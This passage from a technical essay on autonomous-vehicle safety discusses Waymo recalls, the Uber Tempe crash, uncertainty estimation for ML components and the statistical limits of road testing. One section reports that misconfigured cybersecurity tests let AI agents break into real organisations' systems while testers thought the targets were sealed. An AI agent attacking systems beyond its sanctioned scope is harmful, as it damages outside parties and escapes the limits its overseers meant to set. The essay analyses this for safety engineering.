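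Tiền Phong reports that Waymo found the software did not retain the officer's command well enough while he was out of sight. The car recognised the officer and interpreted his gesture correctly, so more training pictures of police officers might not have helped. Traffic often hides people standing in a junction, so this situation is easy to foresee once someone considers how long a signal should apply. Waymo finished updating its cars on November 6, almost six months after the collision.

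### Familiar categories, unfamiliar variants

Floods, roadworks, school buses and police officers would appear on almost any list of street conditions, so these recalls are weak evidence that driverless cars mostly fail when they meet something nobody could have imagined. In several cases, Waymo had already built a feature for the condition, but the feature did not cover the variant that occurred.

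The towed pickup truck comes closest to a real surprise. In December 2023, a tow truck in Phoenix was pulling a pickup backwards and at an angle, so it stretched across a traffic lane and a turning lane. A Waymo car hit the pickup. The tow truck drove on, and a few minutes later a second Waymo car hit the same pickup. In *Voluntary recall of our previous software* (2024), Waymo explained that its software predicted the pickup's movement wrongly because the two trucks were facing different directions. Engineers listing situations to prepare for would certainly have included tow trucks. They could also have included badly towed pickups, but they would have needed a reason to put those ahead of thousands of other oddities.

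Whether an event was foreseeable therefore depends on how broadly someone describes it. A closed road was foreseeable in every one of the freeway cases, but a lane closed by cones, with gaps wide enough for a car that is avoiding another hazard, is much harder to specify in advance. People who already know about an accident can always find a general category that covers it. A fairer check is whether the developers had a requirement, a feature or a test for the variant at the time, but public records seldom contain enough information to apply it.

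The missing entry can also concern the car itself. In the school-bus case, nobody had foreseen how a new prediction method would interact with an old feature. Nothing on the street was new, so no survey of bus stops would have revealed the problem.

Recall records are likely to include few bizarre events, because Waymo can recall its cars only for a defect that it can describe, and a strange event that happens once may not suggest any general description. The lack of unimaginable events in the series is therefore weaker evidence against such events than it seems. But an argument for open contexts based on the recalls should rest on variants and combinations, which the record supports well.

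### An empty field for the cause

The reports on school buses, floods and construction zones each contain a field for describing the cause, which Waymo left empty. Parts of the school-bus explanation appear elsewhere on the form, but Waymo listed the whole automated driving system as the involved component. The reports therefore don't show which program, whether learned from data or written by hand, produced the wrong value.

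In Phoenix, a learned detector may have missed the ramp signs, or it may have found them and a hand-written program failed to connect them with the right ramp. The map may also have lacked a closure that the road authority had announced in advance. A learned component would be at fault only in the first case, and even then its internal representation might be fine and its threshold too high. Waymo's remedy combined better recognition with better information about planned closures, so it fits all of these explanations.

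The 2025 cases involving chains and gates point more directly to perception. NBC Washington reports that the software sometimes failed to detect thin or semi-stationary objects. This narrows the fault to perception, but it doesn't show what the software had learned about chains or whether the sensors returned a usable signal from them.

Investigators with access to a car's internal data can learn much more. In March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road at night in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (2019) reconstructed the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*. The car's sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, when the car was travelling at about 44 miles per hour (20 metres per second). It was then roughly 110 metres away from her, several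 times its stopping distance.

The software then classified her in turn as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle, but never as a pedestrian. Each time the class changed, the software discarded her earlier positions, so it could not detect that she was crossing. The designers had not provided for pedestrians who cross away from a crosswalk. When the software computed that a collision was imminent, 1.2 seconds before impact, it waited another second because the designers had added a delay to avoid braking for false alarms.

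The changing classification is the sort of error that learned components make, and it played a part here. But people decided to discard the earlier positions, left out jaywalkers, and added the delay. The same unsteady classifier might have done no harm with a different tracking program. The Board named the probable cause as the human operator's failure to watch the road while she looked at her phone, and listed Uber's inadequate safety procedures among the contributing factors.

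If Uber had described this crash on a recall form, it could truthfully have written that the car failed to recognise a pedestrian. The similarly short descriptions in the Waymo recalls may leave out just as many separate decisions. The recalls therefore support the claim that a system's intended function covers more than its requirements specify, but they provide little evidence about whether anyone would have found the problems by examining a network's representations.

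### Sealed tests that were connected to real systems

In 2026, developers misjudged a different kind of environment while testing AI agents, which are programs that use a language model to carry out tasks in many steps. To test how well agents can attack computer systems, developers give them practice targets and try to seal those targets off from everything else. Anthropic disclosed in July that it had misconfigured some of these tests, so agents could reach real systems when the testers believed they could reach only practice ones. According to the Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026), the models broke into the systems of three organisations, in tests that went back to April. Google also disclosed tests that were connected to real systems, although its staff had believed they were sealed off.

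The condition was an open connection, which anyone who works with computer networks would know to check. Anthropic attributed the breaches to how people had configured the tests. In terms of a safety contract, one of the assumptions was that every reachable system was a practice system. That assumption was false, so the contract guaranteed nothing about what the agents did, however carefully the testers had reasoned about the rest.

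The testers had set the task of attacking the systems within reach. This behaviour would have scored well in a sealed test, but the test was not sealed, so it harmed outsiders. A component that succeeds at its task can therefore cause an accident if its environment has been described incorrectly.

These tests were more like the fenced factory cell than a city street, but the engineers who had built the whole environment were still wrong about where it ended. A closed environment is safe to rely on only if someone keeps checking that it is closed, because one changed setting can open it.

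### Failures without a denominator

A case report shows that a failure can happen, but it rarely shows how often, because it leaves out the number of opportunities for that failure. Waymo's cars entered closed freeway lanes 11 times in the 40 days from October 1 to November 9. The failure rate would be 0.55% if the fleet encountered 50 closed lanes a day, or 2,000 in total, but only about 0.03% if it encountered 1,000 a day. The reports do not give the number of encounters, so the actual rate cannot be calculated from them.

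Most of the school-bus violations came after Waymo's fix, which proves that the fix was incomplete, but it may still have reduced the rate of violations. Waymo knew of the first event on September 22, 2025, and finished installing the fix eight weeks later. NHTSA opened its new inquiry about 51 weeks after that. Because the second period was so much longer, about 86% of the violations would fall after the fix if the weekly rate had stayed constant. About 61% would fall after it even if the fix had cut the rate by three quarters. Both figures ignore school holidays and any change in the size of the fleet.

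Events in a fleet also cluster. The 13 dated construction-zone entries took place on three days, seven of them on one day in the Bay Area. All the cars run much the same software, so when one mishandles a row of cones, the next is likely to do the same, as the second Waymo did with the towed pickup. The 13 entries may therefore reflect only three or four separate problems. But a single weakness can be worse in a fleet than in a human driver, whose mistake at a closure does not make the next driver repeat it.

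Whether an incident becomes public depends on who observes it. Waymo found its first school-bus event by monitoring its own cars, and nobody received a citation for it. NHTSA began investigating after a media report about another event. Videos on social media made the traffic break widely known. A car that drove through an empty construction zone at three in the morning might not appear in any public source unless Waymo reported it. Recall counts are also a poor way to compare companies, because a company that looks hard for defects and reports them promptly will have more recalls than one that does neither.

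Case reports also leave out nearly everything that went well, such as the school buses that Waymo's cars waited for and the cones they drove around correctly. A fleet can have few serious crashes per mile, as Waymo claims for its own, and still handle closed lanes badly, because closed lanes make up a small part of its driving. Someone who read only the recalls would probably think the cars were worse than they are, but the crash rate alone might not have led anyone to keep them out of the construction zones.

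## Whether a component can detect that it does not know

Investigators can sometimes establish after a crash that a detector failed to recognise something. If the car detected the failure while driving, it could still slow down or call for help. Several methods attach a number to each output that is meant to show how far to trust it. If these numbers were reliable, they would make part of the implicit uncertainty explicit.

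### What a score of 0.8 means

A confidence score is a number that accompanies an output and that people read as the probability that the output is right. SMIRK's detector gives one for each box. In a classifier with K categories, the last layer usually computes a value z for each category, called a logit, and the softmax function turns the logits into scores that add up to 1:

p_k = exp(z_k) / (exp(z_1) + … + exp(z_K))

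Nothing in this formula ensures that outputs with a score of 0.8 are right 80% of the time. A component with that property is calibrated:

P(output is correct | score = p) = p, for every score p

If a detector gives 1,000 boxes a score of 0.8, about 800 of them should contain a pedestrian. If only 650 do, the detector is overconfident, and engineers can add a correction that turns 0.8 into 0.65.

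A calibrated score can still be uninformative. Suppose 800 of 1,000 boxes are right. Detector A gives every box 0.8. Detector B gives 0.95 to 800 boxes, of which 760 are right, and 0.2 to the other 200, of which 40 are right. Both are calibrated, but only B helps anyone decide which boxes to doubt. The Brier score, the average squared difference between the score and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong), is 0.16 for A and 0.07 for B. Jöckel, Kläs and colleagues (2023), in *Uncertainty Wrapper in the medical domain*, use a standard way of splitting it:

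Brier score = variance − resolution + unreliability

Variance depends only on the overall error rate and is 0.16 for both detectors. Resolution measures how well the scores separate right outputs from wrong ones, and is 0 for A and 0.09 for B. Unreliability measures how far the scores are from calibrated, and is 0 for both.

Calibration is also an average over the test inputs. Suppose a detector gives 10,000 boxes a score of 0.95, and 9,500 of them contain a pedestrian. Ten of the other 500 contain life-size photographs of people on bus shelters. In a district where such photographs make up half of the boxes with this score, only about 48% of the boxes contain a pedestrian, though their score is still 0.95.

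The softmax formula helps explain why unfamiliar inputs can get high scores. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a classifier trained on cats and dogs that receives a picture of an airplane. The scores for "cat" and "dog" must add up to 1, leaving nothing for "neither". If the airplane produces logits of 5 for "cat" and 1 for "dog", the classifier gives "cat" a score of 98%. Logits of −5 and −9 would give the same score, because softmax depends only on the difference between the logits.

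### Asking several networks

An ensemble is a group of networks that developers train separately, usually with different random seeds. A program averages their scores and measures how much they disagree. For a yes-or-no question, the usual calculation starts from the entropy H(p), which is 1 bit at p = 0.5 and 0 when p is 0 or 1:

H(average p) = average H(p) + disagreement

If ten networks all give a box a score of 0.5, the total uncertainty is 1 bit and the disagreement is zero. If five give 0.99 and five give 0.01, the total is still 1 bit, but about 0.92 of it is disagreement. Developers usually treat the networks' average entropy as aleatory uncertainty, perhaps from a blurred image, and the disagreement as epistemic uncertainty, which more training data might reduce.

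This reading assumes that the networks differ wherever the data leave the answer open. But they may all make the same mistake, as the 100 copies of BERT did on reversed passive sentences. In *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, Young (2026) proves that disagreement depends on the training procedure in two idealised kinds of training. When all the networks converge on the same best prediction, disagreement falls to zero even if real uncertainty remains. When they fit a fixed dataset exactly, the disagreement is noise left over from their random starting values, and the developer's settings determine its size. Young considers the second case closer to an ordinary ensemble.

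Bayesian methods start from a probability distribution over all settings of the parameters θ, given the training data D, and average the predictions:

p(y | x, D) = ∫ p(y | x, θ) p(θ | D) dθ

Nobody can compute the exact distribution over 7.5 million parameters, so methods approximate it. Monte Carlo dropout runs the network many times on the same image, switching off a random selection of units in each run. The Laplace approximation puts a bell-shaped distribution around the trained parameters. Both methods assume that the approximation resembles the true distribution. *Measuring Orthogonality as the Blind-Spot of Uncertainty Disentanglement* (de Jong, Sburlea and colleagues, 2024) used 50 dropout runs per input in its experiments. At that rate, processing images from a camera that takes ten a second would require 500 runs a second.

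Li and colleagues point out that even an exactly calculated distribution describes uncertainty about the parameters, which nearly disappears with enough training data. A classifier trained on endless images of cats and dogs would have almost no epistemic uncertainty about its parameters, and therefore almost none about the airplane. In their experiment with a Laplace approximation, more training data made the method worse at detecting unfamiliar images, until it did little better than a single network.

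### A guarantee that depends on exchangeability

Conformal prediction produces a set of labels, such as {pedestrian, road sign}, that contains the right one with a chosen probability. The developer takes n labelled examples that she did not use in training and gives each a strangeness value, for instance 1 minus the score of its correct label. She sorts these values and finds the one in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, where α is the error rate she accepts. For a new image, the set includes every label whose strangeness does not exceed that value. The method guarantees that

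P(correct label is in the set) ≥ 1 − α

With 99 examples and α = 0.1, the threshold is the 90th smallest value. If the new image is exchangeable with the 99 others, meaning that every order of the 100 is equally probable, its strangeness is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100, so it has at least a 90% chance of falling within the threshold. The guarantee holds for a poor network too, although the sets will be larger and less useful.

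Distribution shift breaks exchangeability. Suppose 10% of the images were taken at dusk when the developer collected her examples, and the sets contain the correct label for 98% of daytime images but only 18% of dusk images. Overall coverage is exactly the guaranteed 90%. In winter, when dusk images make up 30% of the total, coverage falls to 74%. The sets also contain only labels on the developer's list, so no set for the airplane can contain the correct label.

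### Detectors for unfamiliar inputs

An out-of-distribution detector tries to decide directly whether an input is unlike the training data. Some detectors use the network's outputs, such as the highest softmax score or the highest logit. Others use its internal values. The Mahalanobis distance, for example, compares an input's values h in the second-last layer with the average values μ of the nearest category:

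d² = (h − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ)

Here Σ describes how the values normally vary together, so a large difference counts for less in a direction where familiar images vary a lot. SMIRK instead scores each image by how well a second network can rebuild it.

Detectors based on a trained classifier use its outputs to measure how uncertain it is among its known categories, or a distance to measure how unusual its internal values are. Li and colleagues argue that neither measure establishes that an image comes from outside the training distribution. They trained a network on airplanes, cats and trucks and then showed it dogs. The Mahalanobis distance was higher for a dog than for an image from a known category 53.7% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Training had not required the network to distinguish dogs from cats, so its internal values were much the same for both.

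A larger comparison covered 14 models trained on ImageNet, the standard image collection. With each threshold set to pass 95% of familiar images, detectors that used the network's outputs also passed over 60% of unfamiliar images on average.

Bigger networks and more data improve the detection of unfamiliar inputs, but slowly. Li and colleagues trained a classifier on a network's internal values for both familiar and unfamiliar images, an advantage that no real detector has. Even with a very large network trained on web-scale data, the classifier's error on a hard test was still over 5%. They also tested outlier exposure, which trains a network to be unsure about a collection of odd images. This improved detection on most of their tests of new categories, but cut the network's accuracy on altered versions of familiar objects by more than 10%. A self-driving car needs to recognise a pedestrian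 in fog, so a detector that becomes unsure about everything unusual may be worse than one that never flags anything.

### When detection can be learned at all

Better engineering could in principle fix a weak method, so it matters whether any method could succeed. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024) treats this as a mathematical question. To succeed, a learner trained only on familiar examples must approach the lowest achievable error on a mixture of familiar and unfamiliar inputs as the number of examples grows. This must hold for every pair of familiar and unfamiliar distributions in a given collection.

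Fang and colleagues prove that if familiar and unfamiliar inputs may overlap, no learner can learn to detect the unfamiliar ones for all pairs of familiar and unfamiliar distributions. Some impossibility results remain even without overlap. For standard fully connected networks, detection without overlap is learnable only if the number of possible inputs is finite. A digital camera meets that condition, but it can produce so many images that this helps little in practice. The results are more encouraging when unfamiliar images differ clearly in both meaning and style. Fang and colleagues conclude that people should not expect one detector to work everywhere.

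*A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) finds that a learner can detect unfamiliar inputs under stronger assumptions. The paper confirms that it is not enough for familiar and unfamiliar inputs not to overlap, because infinitely many boundaries fit any finite set of examples. But if every unfamiliar input lies more than a distance τ from every familiar one, the learner can accept anything within τ of a training example and reject the rest. With enough examples, it will accept nearly all familiar inputs and no unfamiliar ones.

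They suggest that practical detectors do reasonably well because benchmark data have helpful properties of this kind. Street scenes often lack these properties. The woman on the pavement and her photograph on the bus shelter can be almost identical in pixels, so no useful τ separates them.

### Three sources and a wrapper

A less ambitious approach is to estimate uncertainty from facts about the situation. Kläs describes a scheme that he and Vollmer proposed in 2018, which separates three sources of uncertainty. Model fit covers the errors a model makes even with good inputs in its intended setting. Data quality covers the extra errors that come from poor inputs, such as dark or blurred images. Scope compliance is the likelihood that the model is being used in the setting its developers intended. A traffic-sign reader tested on German signs is outside its scope in the United States. It can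 also end up outside its scope in Germany if the signs change, and Germany introduced, changed or dropped more than 40 traffic signs in 2017.

An uncertainty wrapper is a program that surrounds the model and estimates these sources without looking inside it. Gerber, Jöckel and Kläs (2022), in *A Study on Mitigating Hard Boundaries of Decision-Tree-based Uncertainty Estimates*, describe how it works:

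- **Model fit.** Ordinary tests give an overall error rate.
- **Data quality.** Sensors or small programs measure factors such as rain, dirt on the lens and distance. A decision tree uses them to divide situations into groups with similar error rates, and fresh, representative data fix the rate for each group.
- **Scope compliance.** Other checks, such as the car's GPS position, estimate the chance that the model is outside its scope.

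The wrapper uses a cautious upper limit on the error rate for each group. If the model made no errors on 1,000 images in one group, the limit at 99% confidence is 1 − 0.01^(1/1000), or about 0.46%.

Kläs gives a good reason for judging a network's reliability outside the model. Information about an image's low resolution does not help the network recognise what is in the image, so training tends to discard it, but someone judging the network's reliability needs it.

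The decision tree's estimate can jump after a tiny change in input, because a pedestrian at 14.9 metres and one at 15.1 metres can fall into different groups. Gerber and colleagues tried five ways of smoothing these jumps for pedestrian detection in a simulator. All five worked, and random forests, which average many trees, were the most promising. But the forests were slower and harder to interpret, and some parts of the Brier score got worse while others improved.

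Jöckel and colleagues applied wrappers to networks that identify blood cells. For lymphocytes, a kind of white blood cell, adding better quality factors lowered the Brier score from 0.00311 to 0.00279 on 2.4 million measurements. Because all the samples came from the intended setting, they did not build the part that checks scope, which would face its hardest test in an open environment. A wrapper can detect that a car has crossed a border, but it cannot detect that the pedestrian ahead is wearing a costume unless someone included costumes among its factors. For boundaries that nobody foresaw, Kläs suggests novelty detectors, which have the weaknesses that Li and colleagues describe.

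### A scope score for street images

Fraunhofer IESE, the German institute where Kläs works, has published figures for a scope check for batches of images. The institute's *Dealing with uncertainties of Machine Learning components (Part 2)* describes the method. Engineers corrupt images with blur and fog, measure how far each batch moves from the training data in the network's internal representations, and fit a curve relating that distance to the network's errors. While the system runs, the curve converts each new batch's distance into a score between 0 and 1.

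| Task | Familiar batches | Unfamiliar batches |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic signs, against house numbers | 0.00–0.11 | 0.88–1.00 |
| People in everyday photographs, against city street scenes | 0.01–0.15 | 0.43–0.47 |

The ranges do not overlap in either row, which is a strong result for ten batches of each kind. But house numbers are easy to tell apart from traffic signs, and the comparison does not include how many people the detector missed in the street scenes. The method also needs a batch of images, and the traffic-sign demonstration used 50 at a time. A camera taking ten images a second would need five seconds to collect them, during which a car at 15 metres per second would travel 75 metres. The score could therefore show that a car has entered an unfamiliar district, but probably not that one strange object is in front of it.

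### Joining the model to the weather

The wrapper keeps the network's own uncertainty separate from the weather. In *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis*, Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance (2025) combine the two for a self-parking car. They start with a hazard, such as failing to detect a pedestrian, and trace the events and conditions that could lead to it, including rain, fog, lighting, a wet or snowy road surface and speed. They turn this analysis into a Bayesian network, a diagram of linked variables, each with a table showing how probable its states are given the states of the variables that influence it. The detector's own uncertainty, estimated with Monte Carlo dropout, is another variable. When a sensor detects rain, the program fixes the value of that variable and recalculates the probabilities of the others.

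A hypothetical calculation shows the benefit. Suppose a detector's output is unreliable 1% of the time in dry weather and 10% of the time in rain. In either weather, the dropout runs disagree on 60% of unreliable outputs and 5% of reliable ones. If they disagree in dry weather, the chance that the output is unreliable is

0.01 × 0.60 / (0.01 × 0.60 + 0.99 × 0.05) ≈ 11%

In rain, the same disagreement means a chance of about 57%. A threshold on disagreement alone would treat both cases alike.

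The system is a proof of concept. Experts supply the first probabilities, which data can refine later. The researchers also use simulation records to learn the limits within which the parking system works. Some of these limits look odd, though a person can at least notice and question them. At high speed in heavy rain, one pair of rules puts the car inside its limits when visibility is below about 2.6 kilometres and outside them when visibility is better. This assumes that the rules measure fog by visibility, as the paper's definitions do.

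### The dispute over two kinds of uncertainty

Many of these methods are meant to separate aleatory from epistemic uncertainty, which de Jong and colleagues explain would help a system choose how to respond. If an object is clearly visible but unfamiliar, the system should ask a person, who may recognise it. If something blocks the view, a person would see the same useless image, so the system needs a new picture.

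Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025), in *Position*, argue that separating epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty fails in both theory and practice. Suppose a learner has concluded that an event is either certain or impossible but cannot tell which. Its epistemic uncertainty is at its maximum if defined by how much the remaining explanations disagree, but close to zero if defined by how many remain, because only two are left. They also cite experiments by Mucsányi and colleagues in which estimates of the two uncertainties had rank correlations between 0.8 and 0.999, so the two estimates carried almost the same information.

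*Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (Bickford Smith et al., 2024) traces the confusion over these two terms to their use for more than two quantities. It shows that the usual formula for epistemic uncertainty only estimates how much predictions would improve with unlimited data, and that this estimate can be very inaccurate.

De Jong and colleagues reply that a high correlation proves little, because hard images are often both noisy and unfamiliar. They tried to change one kind of uncertainty at a time. Varying the amount of training data from 1% to 100% of the full set should change only epistemic uncertainty, and shuffling the labels should change mainly aleatory uncertainty. No method passed completely, and the estimates of aleatory uncertainty rose with the amount of data when they should have stayed level. With an ensemble on ImageNet, however, the epistemic estimate changed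 as expected and only the aleatory one failed. This evidence is better suited to the question than a correlation, and it supports cautiously using ensembles to decide when to ask a person.

*Uncertainty separation via ensemble quantile regression* (2024) proposes a more direct test. Developers collect more data wherever the model is unsure, retrain it, and count as epistemic whatever uncertainty disappears. Young's counterexample shows how this can go wrong. A learner can toss a fair coin any number of times but has to predict a second coin, which has either two heads or two tails. Tossing the fair coin never helps it predict the second, although a single look at the second coin would be enough. The test therefore works only if the new data are about what the model does not know. A company that films only dry streets can double its dataset every year without learning how its detector behaves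 in snow.

### Language models and missing instructions

Language models also produce scores, and Li and colleagues tested a version of BART, a 2019 model, that decided with 96.3% accuracy whether one sentence follows from another. Score thresholds that passed 95% of familiar sentence pairs also passed over 95% of pairs from one other dataset and over 92% from another. The second figure matters more because the model had not learned that dataset's task, which is to judge whether a sentence contains the answer to a question. The task in the first dataset is the kind the model had learned, so it may have answered many of those pairs correctly.

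Unlike a pedestrian detector, an agent built on a language model can ask its user questions. Kirchhof and colleagues argue that this again blurs the line between the two uncertainties, because training cannot remove the uncertainty left by a vague request, but one question may. They would like agents to detect what a request leaves out, ask about it, and describe any remaining doubt in words. Their paper proposes research and does not measure how well agents judge their own competence.

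Asking helps only when the agent can notice that something is missing. If an agent is wrongly told that every system it can reach is a practice target, its instructions appear complete, and it has no obvious reason to ask.

### Stopping, slowing down or calling for help

A good score is useful only if the car has something safer to do. Let p be the probability that driving on leads to a collision. Stopping is the better choice when

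p > cost of stopping / cost of a collision

Suppose hitting a pedestrian is 1,000 times as bad as stopping needlessly on a quiet street. The car should then stop whenever p, the probability of hitting a pedestrian if it doesn't stop, exceeds 0.1%. On a fast road, where another car may hit it from behind, a needless stop might be 50 times worse, which raises the threshold to 5%. If p is 1%, the car should therefore stop on the quiet street but keep going on the fast road. Bickford Smith and colleagues make the related general point that a measure of uncertainty should follow from the decision and the losses at stake.

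Stopping is a good fallback in a car park, where a slow car can stop almost anywhere, but not in a motorway lane. Software agents have the same problem, since an agent that stops halfway through moving a database may leave it unusable.

A detector's alarms also have to be correct. A detector that passes 95% of familiar images raises a false alarm on the other 5%. With a camera taking ten images a second, that is one false alarm every two seconds on average. If one image in 1,000 is unfamiliar and the detector misses 60% of those, fewer than one alarm in 100 is correct. Engineers can require several alarms in a row, but that leaves less time to react, as the one-second delay in the Uber car did.

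Slowing down avoids part of this dilemma. A car that brakes at 7.5 metres per second squared needs 15 metres to stop from 15 metres per second, but less than 7 metres from 10 metres per second. Passengers will tolerate many needless reductions in speed, so an unreliable alarm can still be worth having. But the response has to be strong enough, and the Waymo car's response at the flooded road was too weak.

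### Errors that leave no trace in the score

Some errors are out of reach for all of these scores. A score that a program computes from the network's internal values must be the same for any two images that produce the same values:

if h(x) = h(x′), then s(h(x)) = s(h(x′))

If training causes a component to compute the same internal values for a dog and a cat, no formula applied to those values can tell the two apart. A score computed from the image avoids this limit, but it cannot distinguish a woman from a photograph of her if both produce the same pixels. A heat sensor could distinguish them, but someone would have to foresee the need for one and install it.

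More sensors do not help when the labels are wrong. If the labellers marked figures in advertisements as pedestrians, the detector may give a woman pictured on a bus shelter a score of 0.95, which is correct according to its labels. The networks in an ensemble agree, the conformal set contains the expected label, and the box counts as a success in the wrapper's error rates. Each method measures uncertainty about whether the output matches the labels, and none can check the labels against the intended function.

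The same is true of a requirement that nobody wrote. In the example of the pedestrian hidden between parked vehicles, the input is ordinary, and a detector could be correctly confident that nobody is in view. The missing idea is that people on a street can be hidden from view. Ontological uncertainty sometimes produces a strange input instead, and a score may then alert people to it without identifying what is missing.

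## What testing and operating experience can show

Counting crashes and hard stops can reveal errors that don't show up in a confidence score. If a detector mistakes a photograph of a woman on a bus shelter for a real woman, the car brakes hard, and testers can count such stops without knowing what caused them. They also don't have to list the relevant conditions in advance, because a car in service encounters even those that no engineer has identified. The strength of this evidence depends on how many trials the count covers and whether later trials will resemble them.

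### A guarantee that holds often enough

Burton and Herd call a learned component acceptably safe if it satisfies its guarantee often enough over the inputs it will meet. Written out in full, their condition is

(sum of P(i) over all i where A(i) and G(i, M(i)) hold) / (sum of P(i) over all i where A(i) holds) ≥ AC

As in the safety contract, M is the trained network, A the assumptions and G the guarantee. P(i) is the probability of input i within the ODD, and AC is the accepted level of success. Burton and Herd relate this condition to the economist Frank Knight's 1921 distinction between risk and uncertainty. People decide under risk when they know the probabilities of the possible outcomes, and under uncertainty when they know only the outcomes. Safety assurance should let people decide under risk, in this sense, when they release a system.

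Engineers cannot calculate these sums for a city street, because nobody knows P(i). They estimate a failure rate from test samples instead:

λ = (number of samples that satisfy A but violate G) / (number of samples that satisfy A)

They then check whether 1 − λ reaches AC. Every sample counts equally, however common or rare it is on the road. Suppose a test set contains 1,000 pedestrians in open view and 1,000 partly hidden by parked cars. If a detector misses 10 in open view and 100 of the partly hidden ones, its measured failure rate is 5.5%. On a wide avenue where 10% of pedestrians are partly hidden, it would miss only 1.9% of pedestrians.

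Engineers also tend to measure something easier than the property they need to guarantee. Suppose a detector misses a pedestrian in 1% of images and the camera takes ten images a second. If the misses are independent, the chance of missing a pedestrian for a whole second is 0.01^10, which is negligible. But if the detector misses the same one pedestrian in a hundred in every image, perhaps because of their clothes, the car never detects those people. Both detectors have the same miss rate per image. Burton and Herd call the difference between the estimated failure rate and the actual rate in operation an assurance gap, and they expect engineers to need both statistics and qualitative arguments to close it.

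### Three divided by the failure rate

Suppose for now that the samples are representative and the tester measures the right thing. If a component fails with probability r in each trial and the trials are independent, the chance that it gets through n trials without a failure is (1 − r)^n. A tester who wants 95% confidence chooses n so that a component this bad would pass at most 5% of the time:

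(1 − r)^n ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − r) ≈ 3/r

The approximation works because ln 0.05 is very close to −3 and ln(1 − r) is close to −r when r is small. To show that a detector misses fewer than one pedestrian in 1,000, a tester therefore needs to test it on about 3,000 pedestrians without a miss. If the detector misses one, she needs about 4,700 pedestrians in total, and if it misses two, about 6,300.

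The 95% describes the test, not the probability that the component is good enough. A version that fails at exactly the rate r has a 5% chance of passing, so if a company tests 20 such versions, there is a 64% chance that at least one passes. If the company reports only the version that passed, its evidence is much weaker than the 95% figure implies.

### 275 million miles without a death

Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock applied this calculation to driverless cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016). Human drivers in the United States were involved in about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that its cars do no worse, a company would need to drive them 3/(1.09 × 10^−8) miles, or about 275 million, without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take twelve and a half years to cover that distance.

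Waymo reports that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by June 2026, nearly the same distance. But the calculation assumes the system stays the same, and the cars drove those miles on many versions of Waymo's software. Miles driven before an update are evidence about the new version only if engineers can show that the update did not raise the risk.

The pace of Waymo's driving shows how much the company could prove about one version from that version's record alone. Waymo had driven 170.7 million miles in its first four cities by the end of 2025, according to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026). By the end of the following June it had driven 262.7 million in the same cities, or about 15 million more each month. If a version ran for one month without a crash that seriously injured or killed anyone,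 Waymo could claim with 95% confidence that its rate of such crashes was below 3/15 = 0.2 per million miles, about the same as Waymo's figure of 0.21 for human drivers. For deaths alone, the same limit would be about 18 times Kalra and Paddock's death rate for human drivers.

The environment must also stay the same. A wetter year, like the one described earlier, can invalidate the result even if the cars don't change. The test miles must be representative of the miles the cars will drive later. A company could complete 275 million miles quickly on empty desert highways, but those miles would show little about how the cars would handle a school run. Finally, the trials must be independent. If every car in a fleet mishandles the same row of cones, the fleet has completed fewer independent trials than its mileage suggests.

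### Rates too low for any test

In some industries the acceptable failure rates are far lower. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Software* (1993), Ricky Butler and George Finelli considered aircraft software that must fail less than once in a billion hours. To demonstrate this by the rule above, one copy would have to run without failure for about 342,000 years, or a thousand copies for about 342 years.

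Butler and Finelli argued that engineers cannot avoid long testing by installing two different programs, each of which fails about once in 100,000 hours, and relying on them to rarely fail together. The calculated reliability of the pair holds only if their failures are independent, and nobody can establish this without testing the pair for about as long as a single ultra-reliable program. The same objection applies to a camera and a radar that back each other up. Fog and a crowded street might impair both, and only long experience would show how often.

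Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion by another route in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993). Suppose an observer starts with almost no idea of a system's failure rate and then sees it run for a time t without failing. Under one common way of representing her ignorance, the chance that it survives a further time s is

t / (t + s)

The observer should therefore expect only a 50% chance that the system will run without failure for as long again. Similarly, 271.3 million miles without a particular kind of accident would give a 95% chance of avoiding it for only the next 14 million. She can expect more if she has other good reasons for confidence, such as a simple design that has been proved correct. Littlewood and Strigini doubted that such reasons could make up a difference of several orders of magnitude.

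The safety of driverless cars is easier to measure from operating experience than that of aircraft software, because people accept far more accidents on the road than in the air and a fleet of cars covers a great distance. Statistics can establish whether such a fleet causes fewer injuries than human drivers do, but only after the cars are already carrying passengers.

### Waymo's crash rates

Waymo publishes the largest comparison. It compares its own crashes, taken from reports that companies must file with NHTSA, with police-reported crashes in the same areas. The table shows crashes per million miles through June 2026, regardless of fault.

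| Outcome | Human benchmark | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.21 | 0.01 | −95% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 1.61 | 0.29 | −82% |
| Any reported injury | 3.77 | 0.67 | −82% |

The figure for serious injuries is based on about three crashes, where human drivers would have had about 58. Because three is so few, a standard calculation for rare events gives a wide range for the long-run average, from 0.6 to 8.8. If the human benchmark is exact, the reduction is between about 85% and 99%. For crashes with any reported injury, the count is about 183, and the same calculation gives a reduction of 79% to 85%.

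*Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025), a peer-reviewed study by Waymo's researchers, covers 56.7 million miles. Waymo's cars had 96% fewer injury crashes between vehicles at intersections than human drivers, with a 95% interval from 87% to 99%. None of the 11 types of crash was significantly more common with Waymo's cars, but this is weak reassurance for rare types. In the newer data, for example, Waymo's cars had 9 head-on collisions that deployed an airbag where human drivers would have had 13, a difference too small to show an improvement.

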